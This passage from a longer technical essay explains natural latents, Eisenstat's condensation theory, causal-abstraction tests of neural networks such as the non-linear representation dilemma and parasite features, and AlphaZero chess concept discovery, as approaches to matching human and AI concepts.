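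The pointers problem is to work out which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to an agent's latent variables, and what "correspond" means. Sometimes nothing corresponds, as when someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts. Other concepts describe patterns that help with prediction. For example, you can learn something about other trees by examining one, and an alien with a very different model of the world could notice this too.

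Two agents can make the same predictions with different internal structures, as Quine argued. In *Natural Latents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent can still be certain that its latent variable is a function of the other's.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂. They give the observables the same joint distribution, but each explains them with a latent variable (a "latent") of their own.

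Suppose someone draws two marbles from a bag whose marbles are either all red or all blue. Each marble is large or small at random. X₁ is the colour and size of the first marble, and X₂ is the colour and size of the second.

A latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ if X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. The bag's colour mediates because, if someone knows the bag is red, the first marble gives them no further information about the second. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' latents mediate, so each latent accounts for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂.

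A latent is redundant if each observable alone determines it, so that for some functions f₁ and f₂ the latent always equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). The bag's colour is also redundant, since either marble reveals it. A latent that is both a mediator and redundant is a natural latent.

| Latent | Mediates | Redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the bag | yes | yes |
| Colour and size of the first marble | yes | no |
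| Size of the first marble | no | no |
| A constant | no | yes |

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because it can be determined almost exactly from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are almost independent.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant variable. The first theorem is that Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, X₁ and X₂ share all the information in Λ′, and any information they share has to pass through Λ.

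To prove this, fix a value of Λ. Then X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so they never differ. Let p be the probability that Λ′ equals some value a, given this value of Λ. By independence, the probability that f₁(X₁) equals a and f₂(X₂) does not is p(1 − p). This must be zero, so p is 0 or 1. The same holds for every possible value a, so Λ′ can take only one value once Λ is fixed.

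Bob's latent mediates by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's latent determines it and his partition of the possible cases refines hers. This holds for any mediator Bob uses. If his latent is also natural, each latent determines the other.

This direction of the argument needs only that Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. A comment on *Natural Latents* applies this to people and AI systems. If a human concept is redundant over some future observations and an AI's latent mediates between them, people could in principle work out the concept's value from the AI's latent without seeing the observations. The comment also warns that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine.

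### Why Alice's latent has to be redundant

Wentworth and Lorell also prove that Alice's guarantee requires her latent to be redundant. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent. It mediates because X₁ cannot vary once its value is fixed, so it is then independent of X₂. If every mediator determines Alice's latent, then X₁ must determine it. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine it too, which makes her latent redundant.

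Suppose Alice's latent is the colour and size of the first marble, and Bob's is the colour and size of the second. Both latents mediate, and the two agents make identical predictions. But Bob's latent does not determine the size of the first marble, so his partition does not refine hers. So the refinement check can fail even when the agents agree completely about the observables.

Another comment on *Natural Latents* points out that the proof has to assume separately that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, a constant would have the guarantee without explaining anything, because every latent determines a constant.

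Many pairs of observables have no exact natural latent. Redundancy means that f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), so if every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, only a constant is redundant. A constant mediates only if the observables are independent. Even a small chance of misreading each marble's colour would make every combination of values possible. Practical uses of the theorem therefore depend on its approximate version.

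### Two batches of 1,000 coin flips

In the worked example in *Natural Latents*, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

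The errors are measured in bits of entropy. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Let r be an upper limit on the uncertainty about Λ′ given either observable, and let m measure how far the observables are from being independent given Λ. Then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ m + 2r.

For Carol, m is zero. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

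This bound is loose. The formula counts r twice, once for each observable, but the first batch determines its own median exactly. Counting the two errors separately gives 0 + 0.058, an improvement that Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise. A normal approximation to the flips gives an actual uncertainty of about 0.04 bits. It also implies that the two medians differ in just under 2 per cent of cases, almost always when the coin is nearly fair.

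The median is not a natural latent because it does not mediate. If the first batch has 900 heads, the second will probably have about 900, but the median shows only that heads were in the majority. The example therefore shows how a mediator determines a redundant variable, and does not involve two agents with different latents.

### What Alice and Bob already share

For the theorem to apply, each of Alice's observables must be the same variable as one of Bob's, with the same values, and both agents must give the observables the same joint distribution. They must also divide the observations into parts in the same way, because mediation and redundancy are defined relative to the parts. Wentworth and Lorell allow the agents to disagree about other observations, but they assume that the agents can agree on some division and do not explain how.

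The outcome can depend on how the observations are divided into parts. Suppose Alice divides the facts about the two marbles by marble, while Bob divides them by property, with both colours in one part and both sizes in the other. Colours are independent of sizes, so a constant mediates between Bob's parts. This constant does not determine the bag's colour, even though he and Alice predict exactly the same marbles. The size of the parts also matters, because two long batches of coin flips each give a good estimate of the coin's bias, while two single flips don't.

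Equal distributions do not show which of Alice's observables corresponds to which of Bob's. Suppose a ball is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Alice calls the boxes 1 and 2, and Bob calls them left and right. Each observable is whether a particular box contains the ball. The two observables are exchangeable, meaning swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Alice's latent is the number of the box that contains the ball, and Bob's is whether that box is the left or the right one. Both are natural latents, because looking in either box reveals where the ball is, and the ball's location determines the contents of both boxes.

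| | If box 1 is the left box | If box 1 is the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob agree on the distribution | yes | yes |
| Bob's latent determines Alice's | yes | yes |
| When Bob's latent is "left", Alice's is | 1 | 2 |

The theorem applies and the refinement check passes under both matchings, but the matchings always give different locations for the ball. The six-state example had the same ambiguity, since the AI's largest block could mean either "present" or "absent". Alice and Bob could resolve it by looking into one box together, but not from their two models alone.

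Swapping the marbles would be harmless because they have the same colour. If Bob instead called red "blue" and blue "red", he and Alice would still assign equal distributions, but that swap would not be harmless.

If the ball were in box 1 with probability 0.7 and in the left box with probability 0.7, the distributions would be equal only if box 1 were matched with the left box. Alice and Bob could then use their predictions as evidence for that matching, but the theorem takes the matching as given, so this would be an additional step.

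### Whether the latents have a joint distribution

Alice's model gives the joint distribution of her latent and the observables, and Bob's model does the same for his. Neither model contains the other agent's latent, so the claim that Bob's latent determines Alice's requires a coupling of the two models.

In the exact case, the observables supply the shared set of states. Alice's latent is f₁(X₁), and X₁ also appears in Bob's model, so we can calculate f₁(X₁) there. Any joint distribution that preserves both models must give Alice's latent this value with probability one. Only one joint distribution preserves both models, so the theorem doesn't need to assume it separately.

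In the approximate case, the observables may not fully determine Alice's latent, and then more than one coupling can fit. Suppose that each model also contains a fault that occurs with probability 0.01 and has no effect on the marbles, and that each agent's latent consists of the bag's colour and whether the fault has occurred. Neither marble gives any information about the fault, so the redundancy error is the fault's entropy, about 0.08 bits. Bob's latent determines Alice's exactly if their faults are the same event, but leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about hers if the faults are independent. Both couplings fit everything that the agents believe about the marbles.

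The bound covers every such coupling because the argument for it uses only how each latent relates to the observables. Given Bob's latent, X₁ provides at most m bits of information about X₂. Knowing X₂ leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so, given Bob's latent, X₁ provides at most m + r bits about Alice's. Knowing X₁ also leaves at most r bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, so the total uncertainty about her latent given Bob's is at most m + 2r bits. In the fault example, the bound is 0.16 bits, and both couplings fall below it. The approximate theorem therefore limits the uncertainty but doesn't settle whether the two faults are the same.

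Uncertainty can be small in bits and still include an important possibility, because rare events add little to the average. In Christiano's cat example, the person assigns a probability of 0.005 to a fake that fools the camera, which gives an entropy of only about 0.045 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell earlier worked with "stochastic" natural latents, which the observables need not determine, and found that these gave less satisfying guarantees. They announced a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does an approximate deterministic one. The proof turned out to have a fatal flaw, and the question is still open.

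### When the predictions are not quite the same

The theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but a small disagreement about the observables can undermine it. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample in which a channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and assigns probability 2⁻⁵⁰ to its being unrelated random noise. Bob assigns the same two probabilities in reverse.

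The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is about 50 bits in each direction, which is tiny compared with a million bits. The entire input is approximately a natural latent for Alice, and a constant is approximately one for Bob, each with an error of only about a billionth of a bit. But Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the channel, and Bob's contains none.

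One reader of the post questioned whether this is a defect, arguing that a short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how researchers divide up a system, and that 50 bits is very strong evidence. The reply seems fair, since Alice and Bob hold radically different views of the channel. But it also means that a small divergence is not enough to show that two agents model something in the same way.

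The post suggests other measures of approximate agreement and a more robust way to construct latents. With this construction, Alice and Bob still disagree about how likely each value of the latent is, but they roughly agree about what each value implies for the channel. The post proves a general bound for such latents, but the bound weakens as the number of observables grows.

A commenter on *Natural Latents* said that with a robust theorem, if a superintelligent system were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, some of its latents for that part would have to correspond approximately to human ones. Wentworth and Lorell agreed, and said that a version of their theory based on Solomonoff's work, which uses computer programs to define probabilities, is robust in this way. For the theorem in its ordinary form, approximate agreement between predictions is not always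 enough to guarantee that latents correspond.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for everything two or more observables share. With three or more observables, different groups may have different things in common, so Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives each group of "given variables" its own latent.

In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (2026), Gillen and Chiang explain how the theory scores a set of latents. For any selection of given variables, the score is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to them, excluding information already contained in the latents for larger groups. This score is never less than the entropy of the selected variables. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every selection. In a perfect condensation, each latent can be recovered from any one of the given variables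 it contributes to, which resembles redundancy, and the latents satisfy independence conditions that resemble mediation.

Suppose three marbles are all metal or all wooden, and the first two are the same colour, either red or blue. Their sizes are independent. No natural latent covers all three marbles, because only the material is common to all of them and it does not explain why the first two have the same colour. There is a perfect condensation, with one latent for the material, shared by all three marbles, one for the colour, shared by the first two, and one for each marble's size.

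Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same given variables agree in a certain sense. For each group, take its latent together with the latents for all larger groups that contain it. This combination in one condensation determines the corresponding combination in the other. The individual latents need not match. Alice might use colour as the latent for the painted pair, while Bob uses "match", which is true of red metal and blue wood:

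| Painted marbles | Alice's latent for the pair | Bob's latent for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| red metal | red | match |
| blue metal | blue | no match |
| red wood | red | no match |
| blue wood | blue | match |

Both condensations are perfect. If the four combinations are equally likely, Bob's latent for the pair gives no information about colour, so the refinement check fails. It succeeds once we add his latent for the material. Gillen and Chiang show that agreement between natural latents is the special case in which the latent belongs to the whole set of observables, so there is no larger group whose latent we could add.

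*Elementary Condensation* (2026) summarises Eisenstat's claim as saying that there is a right answer about which concepts are in the data. That answer depends on the given variables, and both agents must start with the same ones. In *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), Demski makes this point about natural latents too, since both theories assume that a few variables correspond and derive the rest. Demski adds that the agents need only agree that these variables exist, so they do not have to be directly observable.

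Real data will rarely allow a perfect condensation. Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for conditions weak enough to hold for interesting data but strong enough to make the latents nearly unique. If the groups of given variables differ enough, the latents of two "almost perfect" condensations should match nearly one to one. Without enough difference between the groups, a small set of one agent's latents approximately determines each of the other's.

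A random walk, in which a position changes by one random step at a time, illustrates the weaker result. Each agent divides the walk into shorter and shorter intervals and uses the positions at the dividing points as latents. If the agents choose different dividing points, their latents do not match one to one, but a few of one agent's positions give a good estimate of any one of the other's. Eisenstat says the theory still needs less artificial examples. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) tries to connect the newer conditions to the original scores.

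### Finding which words refer to which latents

The theorem derives a correspondence between latents from a correspondence between observables, without requiring anyone to supply pairs of latents or search for a map between them. Shared observables determine an exact natural latent completely, whereas the shared sensors and actions in de Blanc's corridor left the middle cell undecided. If two scientific theories agree about two parts of the world, and the newer theory explains everything that connects those parts, a natural latent in the older theory is a function of the newer theory's latents. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check in advance whether their concepts will survive a change of theory.

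They also suggest that two agents who want to communicate could look for parts of the world that have natural latents and use words to refer to those latents. The agents would still have to find out which words refer to natural latents over which parts, and the theorem gives no method for this. It also doesn't show that most human concepts are natural latents. According to *The Pointers Problem*, neither an AI system nor its designers can inspect a person's model directly. They see what the person does, and the person's introspection is incomplete and unreliable. When a commenter on *Natural Latents* asked about applications to AI safety, the reply was that anyone trying to apply the results directly to language models is probably very confused, and that the immediate aim is a more complete theory of agency.

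The shared observables may also be hard to find when two agents have different senses. Suppose a nurse infers a fever from a patient's flushed face, while a monitoring system measures skin temperature with an infrared camera. The system observes what the nurse has to infer, and it may not detect the flush at all. Before the theorem can apply, someone has to find two observables that both can predict, and establish that the nurse's observables are the same as the system's.

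## An untrained neural network mapped onto an algorithm

The nurse and the monitoring system may have no observation in common, but a neural network and an algorithm for the same task receive the same inputs and give the same kind of answer. Only the steps in between still have to be matched. People describe these steps as named quantities, such as whether two shapes are the same, while the network has only its activations, the numbers that its neurons produce. To learn how a network reaches its answers, researchers often propose an algorithm and then look for its quantities among the activations.

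Researchers can also apply a stricter test than refinement by changing a network's activations while it runs and seeing what happens to the answer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if researchers may use any correspondence they like, almost any network passes this test for any algorithm that solves its task. Wrong correspondences can therefore pass, so it matters how freely researchers search for the right one.

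### Swapping values in an algorithm and a network

In a task called hierarchical equality, a network receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if the items match within both pairs or within neither. An obvious algorithm works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

Suppose the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm answers "no". An interchange intervention could replace the algorithm's value for the first pair with its value for another input, whose first pair doesn't match. The algorithm then has the value "doesn't match" for both pairs and answers "yes". The input being processed is called the base, and the input that supplies the new value is called the source.

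Making the same swap in the network requires knowing which part of the activations corresponds to "the first pair matches". The swap copies that part from a run on the source into a run on the base, and the later layers then compute the output. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which matching interventions always have matching results.

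The simplest maps give each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses a definition in which each group has a function from its activations to the variable's values, and some neurons may belong to no variable. Each function partitions its group's states by the variable's value. Refinement requires only that the activations determine this value, while the swaps also require the later layers to use those activations as the algorithm uses the variable.

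Trained networks often spread a quantity over many neurons that also carry other quantities. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to each variable. To make a swap, they apply the map, exchange the assigned coordinates, apply the inverse map and run the remaining layers.

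Distributed alignment search finds the map by training. Researchers choose an algorithm, a layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, then adjust the map until the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of test swaps after which the two answers match. The usual version allows only maps that rotate or reflect the space of activations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, describes this version.

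### Why a perfect map always exists

Sutter and colleagues let the alignment map be any reversible function, and they consider only swaps of values that some input would produce. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer. Pimentel and colleagues assumed the same about BERT. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability one for randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if one ignores rounding.
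- In every layer, each possible answer results from at least one setting of the activations.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network. The main idea of the proof is easiest to see with one layer and one variable. If the inputs are numbered, the alignment map can turn the activations for input n into the pair (n, n). The first coordinate is assigned to the variable. Because this coordinate identifies the input, it determines the variable's value and every other fact about the input, just as the network's full state does.

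Suppose the base is input 3 and the source is input 8. The swap produces the pair (8, 3), which no single input produces, so the map can still assign any unused activations to it. Sutter and colleagues choose activations that lead to the answer the algorithm would give for input 3 if the variable took its value from input 8. By the third assumption, some activations lead to that answer. Changing them very slightly leaves the answer the same, so there are uncountably many such activations, and the swaps can never use them all.

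With 100 inputs, 100 pairs occur naturally and 9,900 arise only from swaps. For each of the 9,900, the map supplies activations that give the algorithm's answer. Choosing the map therefore involves computing the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to be able to produce each answer from some activations. The proof requires enough unused activations, just as Newman's objection to Russell required enough objects to fill a structure.

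The construction uses the fifth assumption only for the natural pairs, where nobody has interfered with the network. A network that cannot do the task could therefore still pass the test for swaps between different inputs, which make up nearly all test swaps.

### Maps that training can find

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it by training. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried increasingly flexible alignment maps. With the identity map, they left the activations unchanged and searched for suitable groups of neurons. The linear maps rotate or reflect the space of activations. The non-linear maps are neural networks built so that they can be run backwards.

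A network with three layers of 16 neurons learned hierarchical equality with more than 99 per cent accuracy. When linear maps were used to match it to the algorithm that compares both pairs, accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests that the two comparisons are harder to manipulate separately there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. On networks with random weights, the most complex map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy in the best of five runs, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

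An algorithm that stores the whole first item instead of a comparison scored about 50 per cent with every kind of map. The non-linear map exceeded 99 per cent on its own training swaps when there were 1,000 of them, but did not exceed 55 per cent when there were 1,280,000. The map was probably too small to fit the complicated function that the proof describes.

A related experiment used networks trained to follow a known algorithm. The task has three pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if pair 2 matches and at least one other pair does. One algorithm, "and-or-and", checks whether pairs 1 and 2 both match and whether pairs 2 and 3 both match, and answers "yes" if either is true. The other, "and-or", checks whether pair 2 matches and whether pair 1 or pair 3 does, and answers "yes" if both are true.

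Neither algorithm's intermediate values refine the other's. If both of the first algorithm's values are false, pair 2 may or may not match. If both of the second algorithm's values are true, one cannot tell which of the other pairs matches. In the layer where Sutter and colleagues had trained the network to store one algorithm's values, the maps gave these accuracies:

| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Linear map, "and-or-and" | Linear map, "and-or" | Non-linear map |
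|---|---|---|---|
| "And-or-and" | about 1 | about 0.75 | almost no difference between the two |
| "And-or" | about 0.65 | about 1 | 1 for both |

Only the linear map, not the non-linear one, identified the algorithm the network had learned. A network trained to store one set of values could also store the other, but nothing in the training encouraged it to.

### Who received the mango

The larger experiments used Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. The task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses its only intermediate variable to record whether the person who gives the mango was named first or second, then answers with the other name.

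Sutter and colleagues tested models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and only the two larger sizes learned the task. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size perfectly or almost perfectly. It also matched the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task, though less accurately. However, when they repeated the experiment on five separately trained versions of the largest model, they could not find a good map for one of the versions that had learned the task.

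The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage, even before this point. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model.

These tests evaluated the map on new sentences, but the names in them could also appear in the sentences used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and evaluation, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised model. On the fully trained model, the non-linear map still worked perfectly and the linear map worked fairly well. One explanation is that the map for the random model had learned something about particular names, whereas the trained model represented the order of the names regardless of which names they were.

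Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Allowing only linear maps may miss quantities that the network encodes non-linearly, but allowing any map makes the test trivial. Researchers have no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in the map in return for greater accuracy.

### Implementation without explanation

Philosophers have long raised a similar problem about physical systems. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, attribute the best-known "triviality arguments" to Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992). If a system implements a computation whenever its states can be mapped to the computation's states in the right order, these arguments conclude, then almost every physical system implements almost every computation. For example, a stone warming in the sun passes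 through a series of states, and one could label them with the successive steps of any program.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a system must have separate parts, and that the causal relations between them must mirror those in the computation. This seems to exclude the stone, which has only a sequence of states. Causal abstraction also requires separate parts and tests the causal relations between them by making swaps. But Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows that these requirements are not enough if any reversible function may define the parts. Geiger, Harding and Icard call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument.

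They give a small example of how a change of variables can reveal a computation that a system does not seem to perform. A circuit for hierarchical equality has two internal units. One records whether the first pair matches, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four items:

| First pair | Second pair | First unit | Second unit (the answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| match | match | 1 | 1 |
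| match | no match | 1 | 0 |
| no match | match | 0 | 0 |
| no match | no match | 0 | 1 |

The second pair matches exactly when the two units agree, so one can describe the circuit as having a variable for each pair, even though no unit records whether the second pair matches. But to change only the first pair's variable, one has to replace the second unit's rule with one that depends only on the second pair. Many people would say this circuit does not really use the algorithm that compares both pairs.

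Geiger and colleagues still count the untrained network as an implementation of the algorithm. On their definition, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system after a suitable change of variables, and they are inclined to allow any change of variables. We can always learn from such a description how to control the system in the algorithm's terms, but it may not explain the system's behaviour. We usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and we want to know how it will handle new cases or what will happen after further training.

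Suppose a child can do hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and we say this is because she compares each pair. We would then expect her to succeed with arrows too, provided she can tell up from down. If she failed, we would conclude that she had not been using a general method of comparing pairs. Similarly, an algorithm explains a network's success only if new inputs affect the right internal states. Geiger and colleagues expect this when the algorithm's variables are native to how the network works, and have little hope of it when the variables are foreign.

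The experiment with separate names supports this reply. The random model and the trained model both passed when the names were familiar, but only the trained model passed when they were new. The reply is less convincing where Geiger and colleagues suggest that even multi-layer reversible networks could not learn the maps in the theorem. This held for the algorithm that stored the whole first item, but training found accurate maps for several others, including on random networks. We therefore cannot always rely on such maps being too hard to find.

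The reply also makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm less informative. If every sufficiently large network implements every algorithm for its task, we learn nothing new about a network by finding that it implements one. The informative claim is that a particular map will keep working on new inputs, which could be false.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without unrestricted maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to check almost every possibility, and they did not re-express the activations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

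They first removed neurons and connections in every possible combination, and found 85 circuits (parts of the network) that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fit its activations. They found 45,543 readings, an average of about 536 per circuit, leaving out readings that differ only by swapping 0 and 1.

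Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. The first computes "A or B" and "not both" and requires both to be true. The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A" and requires one of them to be true. They found 159 ways to match these algorithms to neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Many of the 159 place the same algorithm in different neurons, which may not matter to someone who only wants to know which algorithm the network uses. But the matches don't settle that question either, because they include both algorithms.

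The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of readings of circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

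Rival explanations fit XOR unusually easily because it has only four possible inputs, apart from a little random noise. A small shared set makes both intervention tests and refinement easier to pass. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. This gives no reason to assume that the problem disappears with size, though it doesn't prove that large language models have as many explanations.

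Méloux and colleagues allow that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. But for anyone who wants to recover the concepts a network uses, two incompatible explanations would leave the question open.

### Linearity, simplicity and new inputs

Researchers can make the test harder to pass by restricting the map. Each restriction assumes something about how the network encodes information:

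| Restriction | Assumption |
|---|---|
| The map is linear | Each quantity lies along fixed directions in the space of activations |
| The map is simple | The network stores the quantities it uses in a form that is easy to extract |
| The map works on new inputs | The network encodes a quantity in the same way for inputs that played no part in finding the map |

A good deal of evidence supports linearity. Geiger and colleagues report that rotating a layer was enough to find both comparisons in a network trained on hierarchical equality, and that they know of no pretrained large language model in which a causal variable has a non-linear form. But some small recurrent networks store sequences non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models place the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A linear map can also wrongly connect two things that the network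 keeps apart.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Parasite Features* with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but affects nothing else. Suppose its value is −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". A second number controls the verb, which is singular if the number is negative and plural if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so this number is −1 for each.

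An alignment map can re-express the two numbers as their sum and difference, which is a rotation apart from scale. For "the man", the sum is −4 and the difference (the first number minus the second) is −2. For "the woman", the sum is 2. If we give "the man" the woman's sum and leave his difference unchanged, the two numbers become 0 and 2, and the verb becomes plural. The opposite swap leaves the verb singular. The connection between gender and verb exists only in the map, even though it looks as if the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are".

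Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature, and prove that linear maps can create one whenever the directions in a network meet certain conditions. They found such a map between gender and verb number in Pythia-1b, a real language model without an added neuron. They found another in Llama-3.1-8b for a more plausible hypothesis, that the model adds two-digit numbers by recording whether to carry a one. Giving 27 + 64 the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should then change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had not found such a variable, but a linear map with slightly more freedom did.

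They propose two further checks. The first is to move the activations to many points in the plane that the map uses and record how the output changes. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, inputs with singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry variable, however, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. The second check is to remove the plane. This lowered Llama's accuracy at addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, which suggests that the model hardly uses the plane. The result is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

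Another restriction limits how much a linear map can magnify a signal. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds such a limit into its definition of a representation, though it notes that alignment maps between two given models are not unique. Such a limit would block a map that has to amplify a faint signal but would allow the rotation in the example of the man and the woman.

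A preference for simple maps fits the finding that simpler maps worked as Pythia learned its task. One could compare how complex a map must be to reach a given accuracy on the trained network and on an untrained copy. But researchers who study probes have debated the same trade-off for years without agreeing on how much complexity to allow. Christiano's argument about human simulators also suggests that the intended correspondence might be longer to describe than a misleading one. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest algorithm or the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account of how a network works.

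Testing on new inputs is useful because the test can fail even when the map is very flexible. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle unfamiliar versions of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency. But the test is weak when the new inputs differ little from the old ones. The non-linear maps that matched a network to an algorithm it had not learned were accurate on new items, and the parasite features also worked on new prompts.

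In the mango task, the map for the random model still worked on new sentences but failed on new names. Sutter and colleagues could choose to test new names because they knew that names should not affect whether the giver was mentioned first or second. If people do not yet understand a concept, it is harder to say which changes to the input should leave it the same.

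## Categories compared over chess positions, colour chips and words

Researchers don't have to search for a correspondence if both sides sort the same list of items, as in studies of chess positions, coloured chips and nouns. The list is fixed before the comparison begins, so researchers can't hide a mismatch by adjusting how one side's items map to the other's. But using a shared list assumes that both sides take each item to be the same thing, and that the items differ in every respect that either side uses to sort them. Of the three, chess positions come closest to meeting these conditions and nouns are furthest from doing so.

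### Chess positions

The rules of chess define a position by where the pieces stand, whose turn it is and which special moves remain available. A program and a player given the same position face the same situation and choose from the same legal moves.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that the network's activations accurately predict the values of many human chess concepts. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and asked whether people could learn them.

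Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction in the network's activations. Before each move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations and chooses one. The researchers looked for a direction, involving as few neurons as possible, along which the chosen line of play scored at least as high as rejected lines at every step. For a concept that a plan avoids, they reversed the comparison. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves.

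They then filtered the candidate concepts by whether a student could learn them, which removed 97.6 per cent. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating a concept. It trained on some of these positions and then had to find the final version's moves in others. Students taught this way improved much more than students taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games.

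A filter for novelty removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and as many from human games, through AlphaZero's network. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than those from human games. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games 7,857, although the human positions were slightly more varied as inputs. Because both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, the filter can show that a concept is more prominent in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, but not that no player has ever thought of it.

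Four grandmasters then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. A preprint of the study, by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

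| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

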